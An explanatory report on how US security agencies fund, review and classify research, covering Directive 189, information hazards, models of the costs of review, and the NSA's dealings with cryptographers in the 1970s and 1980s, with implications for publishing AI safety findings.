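# How security-agency funding and prepublication review affect AI safety research

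## How security agencies fund, review and classify research

Security agencies are government bodies whose main work is intelligence, defence or code-breaking. One example is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Such agencies now take an interest in AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable and to find out what harm they could do. They fund some of it, test AI models in secret and sometimes ask to see findings before the public does. The White House explained its interest in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by citing the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI brings.

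American law is fairly definite about when a security agency can review a research paper before publication or stop its release. The answer depends mostly on who paid for the work and what the researcher signed. For example, suppose a researcher finds a way to switch off the safeguards of several widely used AI models at once. The law covers whether the NSA can read the paper first if it funded the work, whether the researcher can refuse an official's request for the draft if it did not, and whether the agency can stop publication if it thinks the finding is too dangerous.

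### Five forms of involvement

Funding is the mildest form of agency influence. An agency that awards grants and contracts decides which questions get funding, and the researcher must deliver the work and meet the award's other terms, which can include giving the agency a say over publication. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) described a Defense Department proposal to make recipients submit manuscripts in certain sensitive areas. By contrast, DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, now promises on its policy page *Fundamental research* that awards for basic work will be free of publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements, except where control is "necessary for national security reasons" or where a project would probably reveal critical military technology.

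Federal grantees also have a duty to report results that they believe need classifying. Under the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the executive order on official secrecy, they must protect such a result and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This clause places no duty on grantees who do not believe their results need classifying.

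In prepublication review, someone examines a manuscript or finding before release and can request or order changes, delay or silence. When review is voluntary, the author may decline it or ignore the advice. The NSA set up a voluntary scheme for cryptography papers in the early 1980s, which Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) described for the Academies. Agreeing to more than advice can have legal consequences. Mayer Brown's briefing *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that American export controls exempt fundamental research only if the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". A laboratory that promises to withhold whatever an agency objects to may therefore need a licence before sharing the same work with a foreign student,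 depending on the technology and the student's nationality. Accepting review seems safer under that wording if the author remains free to ignore the advice.

Mandatory review is review that law, contract or grant terms require, with a penalty for publishing without it. The most developed American version binds people who have worked for the security agencies. In the Fourth Circuit's *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court set out the rules of four of them, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the work of the US intelligence agencies:

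| Agency | What current and former staff must submit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA or intelligence matters to which the author had classified access | 30 days as a rule, longer for long or complex texts |
| Defense Department | Official information on military matters, national security or subjects of significant concern to the department | Authors should allow 10 working days for papers, 30 for books |
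| NSA | Material where the author may be using information not approved for release | 25 days as a goal |
| ODNI | Any publication that discusses the ODNI, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 calendar days, as resources allow |

The agency can strike out passages and pass the text to other agencies with an interest in it. An author can appeal, but only within the same agency. The Defense Department applies its rules to contractors as well as employees, so they can also cover an outside researcher who has had access to its information.

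Classification is a formal government decision that only authorised people may see certain information, and it obliges the researcher to keep the result from everyone else. Under the 2009 White House order, only designated officials can classify information, and only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the information must fall into a listed category. Two of the categories could plainly cover AI safety findings: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. But if an AI company finds a flaw in its own model using its own money, the government normally cannot classify that finding under the order. Separate statutes give the government broader powers over nuclear weapons information and patent applications.

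The order also limits classification. Officials may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic science that is "not clearly related to the national security". If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. When they do classify information, they must set an end date, which is ten years away by default and normally no more than 25. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), ISOO, the government's secrecy oversight office, confirmed that this order still defines the rules. It also reported that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

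A security clearance is government permission to see classified information. People who receive one sign a standard form promising never to disclose such information to anyone unauthorised. For access to the most closely held intelligence, they sign a second form that requires them to submit for review any writing, including fiction, that they have reason to believe derives from that intelligence. Both obligations continue after the job ends. A safety researcher who joins a classified test of an AI model accepts terms like these to see the results.

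### Why safety findings are awkward to handle

Developers need the details of an attack to repair a model, check the repair and look for the same fault elsewhere, but an attacker can use those details as instructions. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information, and safety research routinely produces such hazards. If a paper left out everything an attacker could use, other researchers would often be unable to check it.

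Cryptographers faced this problem decades ago. Wallerstein recorded that officials feared open papers would alert foreign governments to flaws in their own codes and put American codes at risk. He also noted that businesses needed strong encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

The 1982 panel argued that published scientific results rarely have direct military use. It considered practical know-how more important, and said people mostly acquire it by working beside experts for a long time. This distinction works well for engineering and for some AI safety work. A general explanation of why a training method produces unreliable models, for example, gives an attacker little help. But when the weakness is a passage of text that makes a model misbehave, anyone can copy the published passage and use it without special know-how.

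### Directive 189 and the 1982 report

The American rule on unclassified basic science came out of a Cold War dispute. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American technology to build up its forces, and some wanted tighter control over what scientists published and whom they talked to. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine, paid for a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

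The National Academies panel accepted that a great deal of technology was leaking and that some of it had done damage, but it did not think universities were much to blame. Nobody could show the panel a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security, and it was confident that equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more harm. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because American files would not record a weapons designer learning something useful from a journal. The panel itself warned that the lack of cases did not show a lack of Soviet intent.

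The panel argued that when researchers cannot read each other's results, they discover errors later, face fewer critics and have trouble finding earlier work. It said restrictions also deter the best researchers and students from the fields that matter most to defence. Its favourite example was the transistor. It credited the free spread of information in the early 1950s with giving the United States its lead in electronics, and called this strategy "security by accomplishment", in contrast to security by secrecy. The panel did not quantify any of these effects, and one success story cannot show how much secrecy would have slowed the industry down. Later researchers can still look for evidence that restrictions delayed the discovery of errors or kept people out of a field.

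The panel did want some controls. It would have allowed restrictions on university research only where a technology passed all four of these tests:

- The field is moving fast, with little time between basic science and application.
- The technology has identifiable direct military uses, or has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
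- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could supply it has equally secure controls.

The last test is hard to pass in any field where several countries do good work. For research that passed all four tests but did not merit classification, the panel proposed that the agency receive the manuscript at the same time as the publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of such restrictions.

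In December 1982 the administration ordered a review that would take the panel's advice into account. The order, the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), set the goal of a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development and production. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the research is to be classified, and the funding agency should decide whether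 classification is needed before it makes the award. The directive has no middle category for basic research that is sensitive but unclassified. In announcing the policy, the White House (1985) cited widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrain the free exchange of science.

Classification comes with a responsible official, a stated reason, an end date and a route of appeal, so insisting on it may be less harsh than it looks. A quiet request to hold a paper back need not have any of these, and outsiders can't easily count such requests.

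The directive covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not protect a safety team doing proprietary research inside a company. Because it is presidential policy, a later president can withdraw it. It also makes an exception for restrictions provided in "applicable U.S. Statutes", so export-control law can still apply. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported relief among academics but warned of a loophole in the directive and the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers.

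Even so, the rule has lasted. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2003), an overview for Congress, still described classification as the federal means of limiting the spread of fundamental research. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, told the department not to restrict the results of such research unless it was classified. The department repeated the commitment in August 2025 guidance. According to COGR, an association of American research institutions, that guidance advises officials to avoid publication reviews of fundamental research unless a statute or regulation explicitly requires them.

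In March 2026 Mayer Brown called the directive "still-current" but said its premise, that open universities are an asset and not a weakness, was under pressure. So far the pressure has mainly affected people and partnerships. In January 2026 the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, announced measures including automated vetting for foreign influence, more spot checks of awards and a shared database of risk reviews in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. It later told a group of universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August 2026 or lose eligibility for future research funding. These measures affect who can work on a project, which the 1982 panel would also have considered harmful to science, but they don't give officials the right to read a paper before publication.

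### Outcomes and evidence

Security involvement can change a field's openness, trust and progress. Openness is how much of the field's results, methods and data reaches the people who could use or check them, and how soon. Trust is whether researchers, companies and the public believe what an agency and the people it funds tell them, and are willing to share findings in return. Progress is the rate at which the field produces reliable results and gets rid of wrong ones. These can change independently; for example, a secret programme may make fast progress that nobody outside can check.

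A reviewer can miss a dangerous paper or raise a false alarm by stopping or delaying a harmless one. Stricter reviewers usually miss fewer dangerous papers but raise more false alarms, and only reviewers with better judgement can reduce both errors.

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid, soften or hide lawful and useful work because they fear restriction or punishment. *Edgar v. Haines* includes some alleged examples. Timothy Edgar, a former ODNI official, alleged that the review requirement had dissuaded him from writing some pieces and had changed how he wrote others. Melvin Goodman, formerly of the CIA, alleged that the agency took eleven months to review one of his books, when it had typically needed less than two. Richard Immerman, another former ODNI official, appealed against the cuts to his history of the CIA and published about 80 per cent of the deleted material, so the agencies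 themselves eventually judged most of those cuts unnecessary. All three were plaintiffs, and the trial court dismissed the case without testing their accounts. The Fourth Circuit upheld the review rules as reasonable, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)* page. All three wrote about intelligence, and a scientist with a technical result might fare better or worse. Chilling effects are also hard to measure, because an agency cannot count pieces that were never written, like those Edgar described.

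The clearest test of how review affects research would randomly assign similar groups to review or no review and follow both for years. But governments normally impose secrecy where they already see danger, so restricted fields differ from open ones before any rule takes effect. The evidence therefore has to come from less direct methods.

Theory can show when withholding a finding should help, which depends heavily, for instance, on how soon rediscovery, someone else's independent finding of the same thing, would end the benefit. It can't show how often those conditions hold. Histories of cryptography, nuclear physics and the life sciences can trace a decision's consequences, sometimes using once-secret records, but there are few of them and each field has its peculiarities. Wallerstein made this point about cryptography, which in 1982 had only a few dozen researchers and an agency expert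 enough to judge their papers. Statistical studies can estimate the harm a rule does by comparing publications or patents before and after it changes, but they can't count the disasters that secrecy prevented. Surveys can identify work that people gave up, but the results depend on who answers and what they choose to report. Evidence from AI itself is the most relevant but also the scarcest, because the arrangements are new and much of what passes between agencies and laboratories is secret.

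## When holding back a finding helps, and what review costs

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. A reviewer can remove some of these hazards by cutting a passage but can do little about others. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Sometimes the news that something is possible is enough to do harm. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public, which saves an adversary the work of finding out which of many possible attacks is worth trying.

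A researcher might find a passage of text that switches off the safeguards of several AI models. The passage is a data hazard. The knowledge that one passage works on all of them is an idea hazard, which would remain even if a reviewer deleted the passage.

Review can also create an attention hazard, because anyone who notices that an agency has suppressed a paper learns that the paper matters. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He did not estimate how common or serious these hazards are. He thought the best response was often to do nothing, since the dangers of ignorance are often greater. Instead of relying on secrecy, a funder can also spend less on looking for dangerous information, and where partial information causes the harm, the remedy may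 be to publish the rest.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered openness about code, scientific results, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected almost any increase in openness to do good in the near term, because more people could use what already existed. He worried about the period when developers come close to building extremely advanced AI. If they all have the same algorithms, none will have much of a lead, and a developer who needs six more months to make a system controllable may be unable to take them without being overtaken by someone less careful.

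He was more favourable to openness about safety work. Developers get less objective feedback on whether a system is safe than on what it can do, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety, and outside critics may help more there. He concluded that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. That condition is hard to meet for some safety work. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), describing how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not reveal specific vulnerabilities, but details of its monitoring systems or filters could.

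### Attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a published finding helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or if they cannot apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it.

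Some attackers use published research. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 using methods from leading scientific journals. The group built a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacteria, but never carried out the large-scale release it planned. The case does not show how far those methods could have taken the programme.

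For defenders, much depends on whether a fix exists and what it costs to get the fix to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe compared several fields:

| Finding | What defenders can do |
|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it out over the internet |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Develop a vaccine, if one is possible (HIV had none in 2020) |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the lock system, building by building |
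| How to enrich uranium | Very little, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a shelter |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Persuade people to stop trusting voices, or screen their calls |

Software flaws are unusually easy to fix. They are also common and fairly easy to find, so attackers may discover them without help. These are both reasons to publish a flaw once the vendor has had time to write a patch. AI researchers borrowed this practice in 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Critics who wanted the full release at once also used arguments from computer security.

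Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison was misleading because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can remove people's trust in a familiar voice. Detection tools are of limited help because attackers can test their fakes against a detector and use the ones it misses. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more security harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

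Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about the misuse of AI's abilities, whereas much safety research looks for weaknesses in the models themselves. Some of those weaknesses resemble software flaws. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a faulty filter for every user at once, so it makes sense to warn the company privately and then publish. But the company can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A weakness that comes from the way all such models are trained may have no quick fix either, which makes it more like the master key. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also weighs only the effects on security. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, and they said it should be only one input to a decision.

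They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher can say this, so they advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice suits a norm that the whole field shares, but a security agency whose rules bind only researchers in its own country still has to consider rediscovery abroad, which its rules won't prevent.

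### When one person can publish or block

Researchers who care only about the common good will still publish too many dangerous findings if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why with a simple model. In it, N researchers hold the same finding, and none of them knows the true value x of publishing it. Each estimates x with some random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero.

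If x is negative, a single researcher correctly stays silent with probability F(−x), where F gives the chance that an error falls below a given size. All N stay silent with probability F(−x)^N, so the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − F(−x)^N. In effect, the most optimistic researcher decides for everyone. If x = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that somebody wrongly publishes is about 16% with one researcher, 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

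Vetoes produce the same error in reverse. If a paper has a value of +1 and any of four officials can block it, the chance that at least one does is again about 50%, and the most pessimistic official decides. Likewise, the more agencies that review a former official's manuscript and can each insist on cuts, the more harmless material they will remove.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position publish or block on their own less often. They can pool their information, take a vote or demand a stronger case before acting. In a version of the model where true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero, people do best by acting only when their estimate exceeds 0.54 if there are two of them, or 1 if there are four. A majority vote among five people did almost as well as perfect knowledge. By this reasoning, a review panel that votes should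 make fewer mistakes than a series of officials who each hold a veto.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, argues that the curse is not an inherent flaw in collective action, because people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. The higher cut-offs support that point, though using them requires knowing roughly how many others face the same choice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another post, relies on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history may not favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither side has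 a fair sample of cases. The numbers also depend on people making independent errors, but researchers who trained together and read the same papers will often make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate reason for caution: whoever withholds a finding can always publish it later, but nobody can take it back once it is released. This is a good reason for a short delay when the danger is unclear. It is a weaker reason to delay warnings, because defenders cannot recover the lost time.

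### A simple model of the costs

A rough formula can weigh the harm that review averts against the useful work it costs. For each paper, the net benefit of review is about:

p·s·r·H − (1 − p)·V·(d + t + f·l)

The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of papers that are dangerous | 1% |
| s | Share of dangerous papers that reviewers catch | 80% |
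| r | Share of the harm that withholding averts | 50% |
| H | Harm from publishing one dangerous paper | Left open |
| V | Value of one harmless paper | The unit of measurement |
| d | Share of harmless work that review deters | 5% |
| t | Share of a harmless paper's value lost to delay | 2% |
| f | Share of harmless papers that reviewers flag | 5% |
| l | Share of a harmless paper's value lost when reviewers flag it | 50% |

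Of 1,000 papers, 10 are dangerous. Reviewers catch 8 of them, but they also flag about 50 of the 990 harmless papers, so about six in seven flagged papers are harmless.

Withholding the 8 dangerous papers averts half of their harm, or 4H. The lost work is worth about 94V, with 50V lost to deterrence, 25V to false alarms and 20V to delay (figures are rounded). Review therefore does more good than harm only if H exceeds about 24V, meaning that one dangerous paper would have to do more harm than about 24 harmless papers do good. Over half of the loss is work that researchers were deterred from doing, which would not appear in any count of flagged papers.

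The threshold moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Review pays if H exceeds about |
|---|---|
| None | 24V |
| Review deters 30% of harmless work | 85V |
| Rediscovery is quick, so withholding averts only 10% of the harm | 118V |
| One paper in 1,000 is dangerous | 237V |
| One paper in 10 is dangerous | 2V |

Review is much easier to justify on a narrow topic where dangerous papers are common than across a whole field. The RAND working paper tries to narrow review by sorting projects in stages. Researchers first say whether their project is likely to produce an information hazard, and they can skip the remaining questions if they answer no. The few projects that raise serious concern get a fuller assessment, which scores the probability and impact of misuse on a five-by-five grid. This should reduce delay, but a researcher who does not recognise a danger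 may answer no, and an independent reviewer would then have to notice the mistake.

Stricter review can do more harm than good even where some review is worthwhile. Suppose 1% of papers are dangerous, and stricter reviewers catch 95% of them instead of 80% but flag 20% of harmless papers instead of 5%. For every 1,000 papers, they catch one or two more dangerous ones and flag about 150 more harmless ones. The extra strictness is worthwhile only if H, the harm prevented by catching a dangerous paper, is more than 99 times V, the value lost by flagging a harmless one.

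Historical records and statistical studies can suggest rough values for f and d. H is much harder to estimate, partly because of secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who test how far AI helps people with weapons-related biology or chemistry risk breaking security laws or treaties. They often test AI on harmless substitute tasks instead, and governments often classify the relevant data. Restrictions therefore hide some of the evidence needed to judge whether they are worthwhile.

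### Withheld warnings

The formula leaves out the value of a dangerous paper to defenders. If the paper would have prompted defensive work worth D, withholding it from everyone gains r·H − D instead of r·H. In the worked example, the threshold for H rises from about 24V to about 24V + 2D. If D equals the value of ten harmless papers, H would have to exceed about 44V.

Telling defenders privately could preserve much of that value. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory with proof of a danger. A public warning prompts defenders to act, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own risky research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have more to lose, so in the model they stay silent more often.

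In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories that have proof of a danger issue a public warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Public warnings still make an accident less likely, but only by 0.024 percentage points. Ding then adds a confidential channel, which gives defenders two-thirds as much protection as a public warning. With both channels available, 31% of the advanced laboratories report, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. Raising the rewards for reporting without adding a confidential channel produces more warnings but eventually makes accidents more likely, because the rival speeds up after every warning.

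These results depend on chosen inputs and assume a confidential channel that never leaks to the rival, which is a competing laboratory rather than someone planning an attack. Still, the model shows how silence can be most common where the findings matter most, and why publishing and suppressing shouldn't be the only options. Anthropic combined public and private disclosure in April 2026. According to Ding, it announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, but it restricted access to the model and helped defenders patch the affected systems.

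Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general results widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. But legal risk can discourage private warnings too. The workshop report warned that organisations without protection from liability may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help others see a risk.

### Rare catastrophes and reviewers' incentives

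An average value for H can mislead when a few papers could do enormous harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one dangerous paper in 1,000 would do harm worth 100,000V and the rest would each do harm worth 5V. The average is about 105V, well above the 24V needed to justify review. But a batch of 1,000 papers contains only ten dangerous ones, so about 99 batches in 100 would contain no catastrophic paper. In each of those batches, review would avert harm worth 20V at a cost of 94V. Anyone judging review by its record would probably call it a waste, even though its expected benefit exceeded its cost.

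Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers should look at the worst outcomes rather than the average when rare losses can be this large. In review, the chance of catching the most dangerous paper then matters more than the overall catch rate, and reviewers may recognise familiar dangers more readily than new ones. The argument does not automatically favour secrecy, because publishing a warning might also prevent a catastrophe. Someone could justify any restriction by guessing a large enough H, or any publication by guessing a large enough D.

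Reviewers also have their own interests. An official can expect blame for clearing a paper that someone later uses in an attack, but probably not for blocking a harmless one, because nobody sees what it would have led to. Bostrom's 2011 paper quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside secret organisations gain status from access to secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat. The NSA has a further conflict of interest because an unfixed flaw may help its interception work. Companies also have reasons to hide information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal evidence of weak safety practices.

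Navaie proposes that a committee including people from outside the project decide whether to withhold a finding. Its members would have to write down who could misuse the finding and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. They would then choose among full publication, redaction, access for vetted researchers and delayed release, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. A public log would name the members and record what kind of material they had withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would then review it.

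The log is still a proposal, but it would address some of the incentives. Named reviewers would have to defend their false alarms, and outsiders could count restrictions that would otherwise stay hidden. The log could also draw attention to a suppressed finding, as the ban on *Spycatcher* did for that book, so its entries would need to reveal very little about the finding.

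## Cryptography research under NSA grants and voluntary review

Cryptography offers an early record of how often a security agency objects when researchers voluntarily show it their papers. Until the 1970s, nearly all serious work on codes took place inside governments, and people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another private for decrypting them. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA.

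In RSA, the recipient picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product, n, along with a number a that has no factor in common with (p − 1)(q − 1). The sender turns the message into a number m and sends the remainder when m^a is divided by n. The recipient gets m back by raising that remainder to a private power x and taking the remainder when the result is divided by n. The recipient chooses x so that ax leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 3, q = 11 and a = 3, then n is 33 and x can be 7. The message 4 becomes 31, and 31^7 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

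Anyone who can factor n can work out x. Factoring 33 is easy, but Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* explained that nobody at the time could feasibly factor the product of two fifty-digit primes. A pure mathematics paper on factoring could therefore affect the security of real codes.

### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the society and its authors might be prosecuted. American law treated cryptography with defence uses as a munition that needed an export licence, and Meyer thought publishing a paper could count as exporting it. He gave only his home address, but *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA.

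Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could publish their work. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Schwartz thought that publication was legal, but said Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him if he lost in court. He also advised against letting the students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, because a long court case would be harder on a young researcher than on a tenured professor. The students stood on stage while Hellman presented their work. At MIT, Rivest's lawyers advised him to stop mailing copies of the RSA paper. He stopped but later resumed, and the government prosecuted nobody.

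Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA just as Meyer wrote, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work. Wallerstein noted that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Inside the agency, though, Meyer had already been promoting the use of export rules against publication. The researchers could not tell private opinion from official policy. Hellman had already asked NSA staff which areas of cryptography he should avoid, and they would not tell him.

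The NSA was officially behind two secrecy orders that followed. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made wartime patent secrecy permanent, lets defence agencies have the Patent Office bar inventors from disclosing their inventions. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through a foundation for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, an associate professor there. Six months later, the Patent Office told Davida that he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for disclosing its principles to anyone except federal agents. The office did not tell him why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

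Inman told Congress in 1980 that officials had paid too little attention to how they applied the law. This suggests that the withdrawn orders were false alarms, although an agency might also withdraw an order to escape bad publicity even if the danger is real. Inman said that a board of the NSA's most senior staff now had to approve any new order. The agency had also dropped 62 older orders in one recent year. Only seven remained, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

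### Grants and the 60-day clause

The NSA also tried to influence which projects received public money. In spring 1977, two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded both Hellman and Rivest, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had looked for such a law two years earlier, after a grantee asked about it, and found none. The NSF agreed to send relevant proposals to the NSA for comment, but it would not accept advice to reject a proposal unless the NSA gave reasons.

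Reviewing grant proposals turned out to be a poor way to catch dangerous results. The NSA had reviewed and approved the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest could hardly have described the method in the proposal, since he and his colleagues had not found it yet.

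In July and August 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that the two men contact the agency about funding instead. Landau reported that the NSF had already renegotiated Adleman's budget when it told him it could not pay for part of the work for "national security reasons". It would still support his research on number theory and chip design, but not on cryptography. Inman then telephoned Adleman and offered him NSA money. The NSF usually stepped aside when another agency wanted to fund a project, because its budget was limited. Adleman protested because he feared the NSA would classify whatever he found.

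The NSF funded Adleman in December 1980 but added a new clause to the award. He had to tell the NSF immediately about any result that might need classifying and let it review the result before he published. He then had to wait up to 60 days for a decision. If the government classified the result, he had to help secure his notes and papers. In the award letter, the NSF said it expected this to happen only "in very rare instances".

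MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same clause. It said the wording conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, about thirteen months after Inman's letter. Ordinary paperwork may account for some of that delay, which is one of the few burdens in this history with recorded dates.

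The NSA also started its own unclassified grant programme, which the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, had suggested in 1978, and made its first award in the 1982 financial year. A committee of NSF advisers had warned in 1981 that the NSA might come to dominate cryptography if the NSF could not afford to keep up. Inman also obtained a commitment from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Outsiders would find this kind of influence difficult to detect because, as Corrigan-Gibbs pointed out, funding agencies often do not have to explain why they reject a proposal.

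### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman initially wanted a law. His staff drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison sentences for people who published it anyway. Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls, and the bill did not pass. In January 1979, Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He warned that uncontrolled publication endangered the country's interests and asked academics to discuss the problem with him.

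The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined the field. They rejected this partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. None had sought a security clearance, so they had to take the NSA's account of the danger largely on trust. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

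In early 1981, the group recommended a trial that would work like this:

1. The NSA consults the relevant technical societies and decides which research areas to cover.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. NSA staff return each manuscript promptly and explain any proposed change, deletion or delay "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
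5. The author and the journal decide what to publish. Neither has to take part or follow the advice.

The appeal committee had some of the advantages of a voting panel, and the NSA's director did not appoint most of its members. However, Landau noted that its members would need top security clearances and that their decision would not bind the NSA. Even if they told an author that the NSA was wrong, the agency could maintain its objection.

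Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that reviewers could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. The mathematics of factoring, for example, can be both. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government controls. He thought that withholding results would harm the direction and quality of research, and that the agency should do its job in "the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

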